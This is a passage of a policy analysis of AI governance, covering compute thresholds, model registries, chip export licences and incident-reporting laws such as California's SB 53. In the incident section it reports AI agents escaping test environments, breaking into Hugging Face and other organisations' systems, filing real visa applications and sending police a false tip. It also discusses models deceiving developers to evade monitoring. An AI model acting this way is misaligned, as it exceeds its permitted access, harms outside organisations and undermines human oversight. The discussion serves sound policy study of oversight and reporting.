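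Officials would also have to find violations of the ban on recursive self-improvement. These would happen inside a company, perhaps months before any customer saw the result, so complaints from the public would come too late. The new department would need compute reports, inspections and protected whistleblowers. Congress could pass the ban without these, but officials could not reliably enforce it.

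## Compute reporting and model registries in operation

The United States once had the kind of reporting requirement that would be needed to enforce a ban on self-improving AI. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, told the Commerce Department to make companies report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and large clusters of AI chips. The order lasted less than 15 months and led to one known round of company reports.

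### One survey and an unfinished rule

The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from companies to judge whether American industry can support national defence. On 26 January 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a compulsory survey to companies it believed were developing or planning the largest models. The order required the bureau to ask about training plans, security, ownership of the models' weights and the results of safety tests.

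The public knows almost nothing about the answers, because the act forbids publishing them unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence. The bureau's later proposal for a permanent rule, in the Federal Register (2024), includes no findings from the survey. It estimates that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the reporting thresholds, and notes that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the threshold for models. The survey may therefore have revealed more about companies' plans than about finished models. Secrecy was reasonable for details of how companies protect their weights, but it also kept the results out of the public debate over what rules to adopt next.

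The proposal would have made the survey routine. After each quarterly notice, the bureau would have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them and seven days to answer any follow-up questions. A company that stopped large training runs would have had to confirm this every quarter for seven quarters. The bureau estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months' work for one employee.

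The legal basis was more of a problem than the cost. The bureau had to justify its questions by the needs of the defence industry, even when it asked whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Some Republicans in Congress called this a flawed use of the act, according to *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next?*, an explainer from Americans for Responsible Innovation. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) objected to using computing thresholds.

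The government had also split the work between two offices. The bureau could compel answers, but much of the expertise in testing models was at the new AI Safety Institute, which lacked that power. Kolt and colleagues argue that an office receiving such reports needs technical competence, secure systems, independence and the legal authority to respond.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (Wiley Rein, *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO*, 2025). A second order required officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order (Federal Register, 2025). A general freeze on new regulations stopped both the reporting proposal and a companion proposal that would have required American cloud companies to report foreign customers who tried to train large models on their machines.

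The bureau had taken more than ten months to propose its rule, which left four months to finish it. A final rule would have been harder to remove, because an agency usually has to consult the public before repealing one. But a president who opposed the policy could still have repealed it, and legislatures repeal AI laws too, as Colorado's did. The AI Safety Institute, renamed CAISI, survived the revocation partly because the Commerce Department had created it under older powers. It also had support from large AI companies and both parties in Congress, which the reporting duty lacked.

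No general federal duty to report training runs appears to have replaced the old one by early December 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president, at the signing, praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

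The federal compute threshold outlasted the federal reporting duty. California and New York both use 10²⁶ operations to define a frontier model, and *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer from the Institute for Law & AI, describes their laws as an emerging national standard in practice. The reporting duty thus helped later binding rules by supplying a definition, but there is no sign that state legislators had any of the survey's data.

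### Notices to Europe's AI Office

The European threshold is ten times lower, at 10²⁵ FLOP, and crossing it has greater consequences. Under the AI Act, a model above that level counts as posing systemic risk unless the developer shows otherwise. Its developer must test it for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

The developer has two weeks to notify the Commission. A developer that objects must show in the same notice that the model is an exception, for example because it performs much worse than its training compute would suggest. The Commission's AI Office reviews the argument, and the developer's duties for the model continue in the meantime. If the Commission has designated a model on its own initiative, the developer must wait six months before asking it to reconsider, and must give new reasons.

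A developer can release the model without waiting for an answer, so none of this is a licence. The AI Office uses the notice to identify whom to supervise. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself and order a dangerous one off the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The duties had started a year earlier, in August 2025, so the office had time to receive notices and question developers before it could punish anyone. Europe adopted reporting and binding duties in one law but phased in enforcement. People who want both together usually propose something close to this.

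Outsiders can't easily check how well the system works. The act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but not the notices or the arguments in them. The research group Epoch AI counted more than 30 publicly announced models above 10²⁵ FLOP by June 2025. That count gives a rough idea of how many models the list might eventually include, though some of them may never have been sold in Europe.

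The first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, did not address general-purpose models. Kolt and colleagues cite this as a case of regulators caught off guard because they lacked information. That explanation is only partly convincing, because OpenAI had announced GPT-3, a large general-purpose language model, in 2020 and described it in a public paper. The drafters would have learned from a registry that such models existed, which they could already have known, but not how quickly hundreds of millions of people would start using them.

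The act also creates a public database for high-risk systems, such as hiring software. A provider must enter its name, the system's purpose and the countries where the system is sold. Entries on policing and migration go into a section that the public can't see. The EU has postponed the high-risk category for these uses until December 2027, so the database is unlikely to hold many entries before then. Even with more entries, it would not reveal much about frontier models, since it lists particular uses of AI and not the models behind them.

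### Counting the operations

Both thresholds require a developer to estimate how much computing a training run used. For most language models, a good approximation is

*C* = 6 × *N* × *D*

where *C* is the number of operations, *N* the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) and *D* the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

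Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is nearly four times the European threshold but 38% of the American one.

A second method estimates compute from the hardware used. Meta reported 30.84 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, each capable of about 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. If the chips ran at 40% of their maximum speed, the total was about 4.4 × 10²⁵ operations, 16% more than the first estimate. The Commission's guidelines allow either method and a 30% margin of error. The difference between the two estimates would matter only for a model close to the threshold.

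Deciding what to count is harder, because developers now train models in several stages and much of the recent improvement comes from the later ones. Suppose Northmoor also builds a model smaller than Tern, using 8 × 10²⁵ operations for its main training run and 4 × 10²⁵ for later training. The total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ exceeds the American threshold, though neither stage does so alone. The 2024 proposal covered any "training run" above 10²⁶ and had no rule for adding stages together. The European and Californian laws count the cumulative total.

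### How a fixed threshold ages

Belfield explains that governments would prefer to regulate dangerous capabilities directly, but often nobody knows what a model can do until its developer has trained or even released it. They use compute because it can be measured beforehand. Its usefulness depends, as Belfield acknowledges, on more compute continuing to mean more capability, and on the relation between the two staying fairly stable.

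It hasn't been stable. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model, which matched or beat Llama 3.1 on most of the tests that DeepSeek reported. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and the formula counts only those 37 billion.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
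| GPT-4 (2023) | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 2 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1 (July 2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Tern (invented) | Not specified | Not specified | 3 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

DeepSeek trained V3 with less than a tenth of the compute that Meta had used for Llama 3.1 five months earlier. Llama 3.1 is above the European compute threshold and V3 is well below it, though a regulator would have had similar reasons to examine either model.

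This was a large jump, but it was part of a general trend. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations two years later using an eighth of the compute, or about 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations. A law with a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ would not cover the later model, even though it performs as well as the original.

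Developers can also get better answers by running a trained model for longer on each problem. A model that writes 100 times as many tokens before answering uses about 100 times as much compute, but none of it counts towards the training total. The training-compute threshold therefore applies equally to a model that answers at once and the same model running for hours as an agent.

A third difficulty comes from distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. In January 2025 DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, mostly written by its R1 reasoning model, to improve several smaller models. If each example averaged 5,000 tokens, training a 32-billion-parameter model on them once would take about 7.7 × 10²⁰ operations. That is less than a ten-thousandth of the European threshold, yet the smaller models became much better at mathematics. The Commission's guidelines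 count the computing a developer uses to produce training data, but a developer that distills a competitor's model may not know how much computing went into that model.

A fixed threshold can also become too broad. Belfield cites a projection that the largest training run could reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, which is 2,000 times the American threshold of 10²⁶. By then, many ordinary models could exceed the threshold. Raising it would exempt them, but it would also exempt more of the efficient models that are as capable as the largest ones.

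### Proposed repairs

The simplest fix is to let officials change the threshold. The 2023 order told the Commerce Department to update its threshold regularly, and the Commission can amend the European one without new legislation. This helps only if officials know which way to move the threshold, since they must raise it to correct one kind of error and lower it to correct the other.

Lawmakers can combine compute thresholds with other criteria. The 2023 order set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, since a fairly small model of this kind might help someone design a pathogen. The Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ after considering its test results, number of users and other features. New York and California apply most of their duties only to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, which exempts small companies from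 those duties even if they develop a dangerous model.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, defines frontier AI by its capabilities, with no fixed compute threshold. This definition should stay useful longer than a threshold would, but developers can't be confident before training that a model will meet it. A law that used it to require advance notice would leave companies unsure whether they had to file.

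The most practical fix is probably to use compute only to decide which companies to question, and test results to decide what duties they have. The Commerce Department's proposal would have worked partly like this, because the first notice only prompted questions. An outdated threshold then does less damage than it would in a licensing law. If it is too low, some companies lose a few hundred hours of staff time, whereas a licensing threshold that is too low could keep harmless models off the market. But a threshold that is too high misses models under either system, so officials also need a way to ask about models below it.

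### Registries that list companies

Congress never created the national registry that Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly proposed in 2023. The nearest American equivalent is New York's disclosure statements, which become compulsory in January 2027. These mainly identify companies and their owners, so an official could use one to find the developer Northmoor without learning that its model Tern exists. Few developers meet both the compute and the revenue thresholds, so the register will list few companies. Its usefulness will depend largely on whether the office also asks for a list of models.

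Some of what a model registry would contain is becoming public through developers' own reports. California requires developers to publish a report for each new frontier model they release that includes the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. Officials could build a basic register of released models from these documents, but it would omit models that companies use only internally, which officials are least likely to hear about from anyone else.

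### Registration as permission in China

China has far more experience with registration than any other country. Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms can influence public opinion have had to file details with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, within ten working days of launching the service. The regulator published its first 30 entries that August, including algorithms from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. At this stage, the system mostly listed algorithms already in use.

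China's generative AI rules, which took effect in August 2023, require providers of public services that can influence opinion to complete a security assessment as well as a filing. This requirement is not labelled a licence, but in practice a company waits for acceptance before it opens a service to everyone. Baidu showed its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but could not offer it to the general public until 31 August.

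A technical standard from February 2024 requires a company making a filing to have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample and refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2024 that officials also tested models themselves.

By the end of 2024 the regulator had accepted 302 generative AI services, 238 of them during that year. Local offices had recorded another 105 applications through a simpler registration for those using a model someone else had already filed. The number of accepted services reached 346 by the end of March 2025 and has grown since. A registry with the power to refuse services can therefore process hundreds of them, though these figures don't include companies that withdrew or never applied.

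China has the clearest example of a registry that became a binding rule. Officials already had an online filing system, staff to run it and companies used to filing, and they added tests about 17 months after filings began. This supports the claim that a registry can make licensing easier to introduce. But the Chinese government had long required permission for websites and publications, and it acted soon after ChatGPT became popular. It would probably have required permission for chatbots even without the registry, though perhaps more slowly.

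It is also a poor guide to safety. The tests mainly cover political content, discrimination and similar problems in a model's output. They apply only to services for the public, so a company can train a powerful model and use it internally without filing. Compute reporting is meant to find such models.

### Chip licences without a register

In November 2026 the American government extended its binding licensing rules for AI chips without first building a general register of computing power. Since November 2023, companies headquartered in China have needed licences for advanced AI chips wherever they operate (Hogan Lovells, *BIS’s new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*), but they could still rent the chips in other countries' data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November,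 requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, times the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. At 40% of their maximum speed, that many chips would take more than ten years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations.

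Under the 2024 reporting proposal, owners would have had to report only clusters of about 100,000 H100s or more, counted at the same 16-bit precision. The licence requirement begins at less than 1% of that size. The two rules have different targets, since the reporting proposal concerned American industry in general and the licence requirement concerns foreign rivals. Still, the comparison shows that governments don't always start with reporting when they consider a danger serious enough.

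The bureau could manage without a register because it already ran a licensing system for exports. Its officials only have to establish where chips are going and who will use them, not whether a model is safe. The rule also makes chip exporters and data centres collect the missing information by investigating their customers, including indirect owners. An earlier chip rule, from January 2026, required some licence applicants to list their remote users in China and seven other places, according to its text in the Federal Register.

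The new rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. It exempts American-headquartered companies if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements, which gives companies a strong reason to report. The 2024 proposal could create such a reason only through penalties.

Under this approach, a seller needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the prohibited use, so a careless or dishonest intermediary can still hide the real customer. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) notes that the bureau did not quantify the computing power involved. Without that figure, it is hard to tell whether 12 million is a sensible limit or how much trade the rule will affect. The cloud reporting rule that the government abandoned in 2025 would have given officials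 some of this information, at least for American cloud companies.

Accumulated data did not prompt the rule either. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes it as the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive. As with the American drug laws, a public controversy seems to have mattered more than any reporting system.

Like the 2023 reporting duty, the rule depends on executive action. It also formally removes the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required licences for advanced chips across most of the world. The Trump administration abandoned that scheme too, announcing in May 2025 that it would not enforce it. The narrower licence requirement for Chinese companies survived the change of president. Bipartisan support for restricting China probably explains this better than any difference between reporting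 and licensing.

The first practical test comes on 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit must obtain a licence by then or face future export restrictions. The bureau will know who has applied, but it will have to rely on exporters' checks, informants and its own investigations to find operators who should have applied and did not.

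## Incident reporting in operation

California's SB 53 made incident reporting compulsory for frontier developers on 1 January 2026. In the eleven months since, AI agents have entered the systems of several outside organisations without being instructed to, yet no developer clearly had to report any of these cases to the state. The public learned about them from companies that chose to disclose them, the affected organisations, government testers and journalists.

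### Four reporting duties

SB 53 is the narrower law that Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer that discovers a "critical safety incident" has 15 days to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to warn a suitable authority, such as the police. The law requires the office to review the report but not to investigate. The attorney general can seek fines only from developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, so a smaller developer has the same duty but faces no fine for ignoring it.

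From the beginning of 2027, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 shorten the deadline to 72 hours. Both define an incident in essentially the same way as California, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). KPMG notes that the Illinois law, enacted in mid-2026, adds requirements of its own.

In the EU, developers of models with systemic risk must report "serious incidents" to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 adds deadlines. Companies that signed it promised a first report within two days if an incident disrupts critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

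| Law | In force | What counts | Deadline after discovery | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Death or injury from loss of control or stolen model weights; catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Essentially the same | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger | A new state office |
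| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Essentially the same | 72 hours | State authorities |
| EU, AI Act | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Death or serious harm to health; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay" | AI Office |

A short reporting deadline gets a warning out sooner, but the first report will contain more guesses. Developers might also disagree about when they "discovered" an incident, since an engineer may notice unusual traffic weeks before anyone establishes that an agent caused it.

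John Bailey's AEI report *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three state laws as a common approach built on transparency, published safety frameworks and incident reporting. Bailey thinks governments should begin by requiring transparency, because detailed rules can't keep up with the technology. This is a good argument against detailed safety standards, but it also applies to reporting laws, because a statute has to define what developers must report and that definition can go out of date. California's definition did not cover the most important AI incident of 2026, which happened less than seven months after the law took effect.

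### Agents in other organisations' systems

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the internet and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. OpenAI disclosed the incident, published a technical report and allowed an outside investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), the attack followed a breakout by OpenAI's agents that had lasted for months. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's announcement.

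OpenAI handled a second case worse. It discovered that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, but took a month to tell the Australian government, and then did so through a general public email address. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings before completing its investigation.

Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems while an outside laboratory was testing it. Google took nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment, according to Fischer and Presta.

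Two of Anthropic's cases were less like hacking. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa application. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and filed 20 incomplete applications in May and August, none of which the department processed. Another model sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic didn't detect the tip until late September and informed the police in early October.

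In October, agents run by the evaluation firm Trajectory Labs tried to break into the website of the research group Epoch AI. Neely (2026) reports in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* that both organisations published accounts on the same day in November, though neither was required to.

| Organisation affected | How the case became public | Delay | Did a reporting duty apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
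| Hugging Face | OpenAI disclosed it | Weeks at most after the attack | Not in California; disputed in the EU |
| Australian Medicare statistics portal | OpenAI informed the government | A month after OpenAI discovered it | No US duty clearly applied |
| Three companies, during a test of Gemini | Google responded to a newspaper | Nearly two months | No US duty clearly applied |
| US State Department | Anthropic disclosed it | About five months after the first application | No US duty clearly applied |
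| Philadelphia police | Anthropic disclosed it | Over two months, mostly before Anthropic noticed | No US duty clearly applied |
| Epoch AI | Both organisations published reports | About a month | No |

In the Philadelphia case, even if the false tip had been a reportable incident, the two months before Anthropic noticed it would not have counted toward the deadline. New York's 72-hour deadline would have shortened only the last and smallest part of the delay. In the Australian case, however, OpenAI already knew about the breach, so a deadline of either 15 days or 72 hours would have made a large difference if the incident had qualified.

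The Gemini and Epoch cases show another gap in the American laws, which put the reporting duty on developers even though outside firms were running the tests. An evaluation firm may learn of an incident before the developer does, and it has a commercial reason not to embarrass a client. If the firm doesn't tell the developer, the developer can't report the incident.

The burst of disclosures after July may also exaggerate how quickly the danger grew. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, note that after the Hugging Face attack, developers soon identified incidents at other firms that nobody had previously found or disclosed. Some of the rise therefore probably reflects more careful searching. One company's disclosure prompted others to check their own records, which supports sharing reports but makes the number of cases a poor guide to the trend.

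### Why SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face attack

California officials said the attack did not meet the state's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). This is unsurprising given the statute's definition of a critical safety incident, which covers four kinds.

Theft or alteration of a model's weights, or loss of control of a model, counts if it leads to death or bodily injury. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the statute defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage in a single incident, and the attack was far below that scale.

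The fourth kind requires no injury and covers a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. It excludes behaviour in a test designed to provoke such deception. OpenAI was testing its models' cybersecurity skills, so the exclusion might not have applied. But the state would still have had to find that the models deceived OpenAI and that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk. Both findings require judgement, and the developer is the first to judge them when it decides whether to file.

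This threshold works badly for learning because most useful warnings come before anyone is hurt. The United Airlines crew that narrowly missed a mountain near Dulles in 1974 would have had nothing to report under a rule that required an injury. Under its definition, California would receive its first reliable reports of loss of control only after the harm they were meant to help prevent.

A high threshold spares companies from having to report every odd laboratory result, and it spares a small state office from sorting through thousands of trivial reports. Legislators could keep most of these advantages if the threshold were entry into somebody else's system instead of injury.

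OpenAI proposed something close to this in August. It asked California to extend SB 53, which it had once opposed, to models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor those models for serious incidents. These would include conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The definition is narrow and would probably exclude the visa applications and the false police tip. But unlike a shorter deadline, the duty to monitor addresses the detection problem in the Philadelphia case.

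### The AI Office's first investigations

OpenAI also told the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face attack, though it is unclear whether the company had to. Fischer and Presta point out that the attack did not kill or injure anyone, disrupt critical infrastructure, infringe fundamental rights or seriously harm property, at least on an ordinary reading of those terms. The Commission's guidance treats serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it isn't binding.

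A second doubt is whether the AI Act applied at this stage of the model's development. The act generally excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, and the attack began in an internal test. But the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and a model attacking a company over the internet is no longer in a closed laboratory. The Commission also considers that a model's lifecycle under the act starts with its main training run, well before release.

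Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the act did require a report in this case but may not in future ones. This is worrying even if their reading is correct, because a developer's lawyers need to know within days whether a duty applies, and they can't work that out from a definition that takes legal scholars months to interpret.

The AI Office nevertheless did more with its information than any American authority has publicly done. It judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. By October it was also investigating Anthropic, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

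On 24 August, three weeks after it gained enforcement powers, the office sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models. Developers whose models pose systemic risk got additional questions about their safety duties, which include incident reporting. Mätzler, who represents such companies, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision had been very cooperative until then, and that the office now expected companies to have their documents ready. The office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models.

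These requests matter because they don't depend on how a developer interprets "serious incident". The office can ask every large developer whether its agents have left their test environments, and can fine a company that gives a misleading answer. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power under SB 53 and must mostly wait for reports.

It is too early to say whether the European investigations will make models safer, since the office has not announced their results. It is also unclear why OpenAI notified the office. The company may have believed the law required a report, or wanted good relations with a regulator whose power to impose fines began in August.

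### Federal guidance without a federal duty

No federal law clearly requires American developers to report a breakout. After Anthropic's disclosures in October, a White House task force on AI said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the reporting process. This instruction is weaker than a statute, however, and a company that ignored it would not face a fixed penalty.

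The next day, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). It gives developers ten voluntary practices for training and evaluating agents. Seven cover preparing for, detecting, responding to and recovering from incidents. The other three are coordinating with affected organisations, notifying the government and sharing information publicly.

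In the guidance, a "control incident" happens when an agent's "significant uninstructed actions" break its operator's limits or weaken human oversight. "Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take the action. If a criminal tricks an agent into stealing files, the theft isn't primarily a control incident. The definition doesn't require harm to anyone outside the company, so both the Hugging Face attack and the visa applications appear to meet it.

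A control "near miss" is an event that did not become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Suppose Tern, the invented model, finds a password that would let it out of its test environment but does not use it. That could be a near miss. If Tern used the password to leave without permission, that would probably be a full control incident, even if Tern did no damage.

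This definition is much better for learning than California's because it depends on what the agent did, not on whether someone happened to get hurt. But each company must largely decide for itself what counts as "significant". Under the guidance, developers should create their own severity scores, and a common scoring method is listed as an area for future work. Until there is one, two companies could record the same event differently and both follow the guidance.

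Other basic work remains unfinished. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 400 people in May, lists future work that includes collecting evidence, sharing information about incidents and deciding what developers, their customers and users are each responsible for. Reporting probably needs less preparation than licensing, as advocates of reporting first often assume, but it too depends on standards that are still incomplete.

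### What incident databases can count

Researchers and nonprofits were collecting reports of AI incidents well before governments required reporting. The best known collection, the AI Incident Database, started at the Partnership on AI, an industry and civil society group. By 2024 the database held more than 2,000 reports, mostly news articles submitted by volunteers and editors. The OECD runs a monitor that uses software to find incidents in news coverage.

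These collections are useful for showing that a kind of failure can happen. A hospital planning to buy an AI system can look for failures in similar systems. The collections are much less useful for estimating how often failures happen, because somebody has to notice an event, and usually a journalist has to write about it, before it is included. Journalists may write dozens of articles about a chatbot's rude reply to a celebrity and none about an agent that deletes a small company's files. The AI Incident Database also concentrates on harm from systems already in use, so it is poorly suited to recording near misses inside laboratories.

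Even a complete count of incidents would have to be compared with how much people used AI to show whether the rate of incidents was rising. Stanford University's AI Index, which relies on the AI Incident Database, counted 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than in 2023. But the number of people using ChatGPT each week roughly tripled between late 2023 and late 2024. If AI use in general grew as fast, incidents per user fell by nearly half. If use in the riskiest settings grew more slowly, the rate there might have risen.

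Aviation authorities calculate accident rates by comparing accidents with hours flown. For AI agents, the nearest equivalent might be hours worked or tasks attempted, but none of the American incident reporting duties requires either figure. Matias and Zhang report that developers had released hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026, and that half of the tools people downloaded were for use in unconstrained environments. These figures give some idea of the scale of exposure, but a tool that one person downloaded and forgot counts the same as one that runs all day.

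Differences in detection can make a company with fewer incidents appear to have more. Suppose Northmoor's agents escape their test environment ten times in a year, and good monitoring catches nine of the escapes. A rival's agents escape 50 times, but the rival catches only five. If both companies report honestly, the database will contain almost twice as many incidents from Northmoor, although its rival had five times as many escapes. A regulator that used raw counts to choose whom to punish would encourage companies to monitor less.

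The collections are hard to combine because their categories are inconsistent, so a merged count would mix different kinds of event. Wei and Heim observed that no consensus definition of an AI incident had emerged by July 2025. Tern's harmless escape to an outside server is a near miss under their definition but a control incident under the federal guidance. It probably isn't reportable in California, and whether it is reportable in Europe is disputed.

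Mandatory reporting could fix some of these problems, since a regulator can require one form, one set of categories and a measure of exposure. California and New York don't do this. The short reports they require may help officials respond to a particular event but won't support an estimate of risk.

Reporting by developers alone will also miss many incidents involving models that anyone can download. Once a company has published a model's weights, it may never learn what others do with it. In June 2026 researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. Matias and Zhang recommend collecting reports from everyone in the chain between the developer and the user. They also want coverage to depend partly on an agent's autonomy, tools and setting, because the amount of computing used in training is a poor measure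 of all three.

### Proposals to make reporting work

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, makes seven recommendations to lawmakers:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Cover incidents during training, evaluation and a developer's internal use of a model.
3. Require independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses.
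4. Make it easier to identify which agent was responsible.
5. Specify what data developers must preserve.
6. Try out safe harbours to encourage early and honest reports.
7. Make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do it, and share the lessons across the industry.

The first two would have made it mandatory to report the Hugging Face attack. The fourth would help an organisation that finds an intruder in its systems but can't tell whose agent it was. The sixth responds to companies' fear that a frank report will be used in a lawsuit.

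The third and seventh recommendations would probably do the most to ensure that incident reports lead to safer models. GovAI notes that the EU does not require independent investigations of incidents or routine sharing of their lessons with other developers. OpenAI's disclosures and METR's investigation produced concrete lessons about the Hugging Face attack, but the investigation was voluntary and its limited scope left important questions unanswered.

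Several of these proposals are binding rules that go beyond a duty to inform, because they require a developer to keep certain logs, admit an investigator and repair a fault. GovAI's list therefore weakens the case for a long period of pure reporting. If people can't learn much from a reporting system until it has the power to investigate and order repairs, a government that postpones all such powers until reporting "works" may wait indefinitely.

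Including near misses would also make the volume of reports a problem. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer runs ten million agent tasks a year, one in 100,000 leads to a control incident, and there are ten near misses for every incident. The developer would file 1,100 reports a year, or more than four every working day. A few large companies could easily send a small state office more reports than it can handle. The office would need a severity scale to decide which reports to read first, and the federal agencies have not yet written one.

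The Carnegie Endowment paper *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) defends California's approach more broadly, presenting SB 53 as a way to reduce the evidence dilemma. Companies know most about their models, so the law relies on them to design safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies then verify the companies' claims, and legislators use the results to write better laws. The paper calls SB 53 "a critical first step" and says California should also strengthen outside evaluation, make sure the government receives enough information on serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research.

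Brookings makes a similar case, describing annual updates to safety frameworks, quarterly summaries to regulators and incident reports as a continuous feedback loop. The quarterly summaries cover large developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, so California's office can learn about unreleased models even when no reportable incident has happened.

The "verify" half of the approach is the weaker one so far. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI might have broken SB 53 by failing to publish risk assessments it had promised, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). The accusation may be wrong, but it shows that published commitments give outsiders something to check. In this case, a private group raised the concern publicly.

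### Whether reports have changed any rule

Supporters of reporting first predict that reports will lead to better rules. So far, no new rule in any of these places appears to be based on legally required reports. California has not published a count of the incident reports it has received, and New York and Illinois have not started collecting theirs. The EU's case led to an investigation, which applies existing rules and may or may not lead to new ones.

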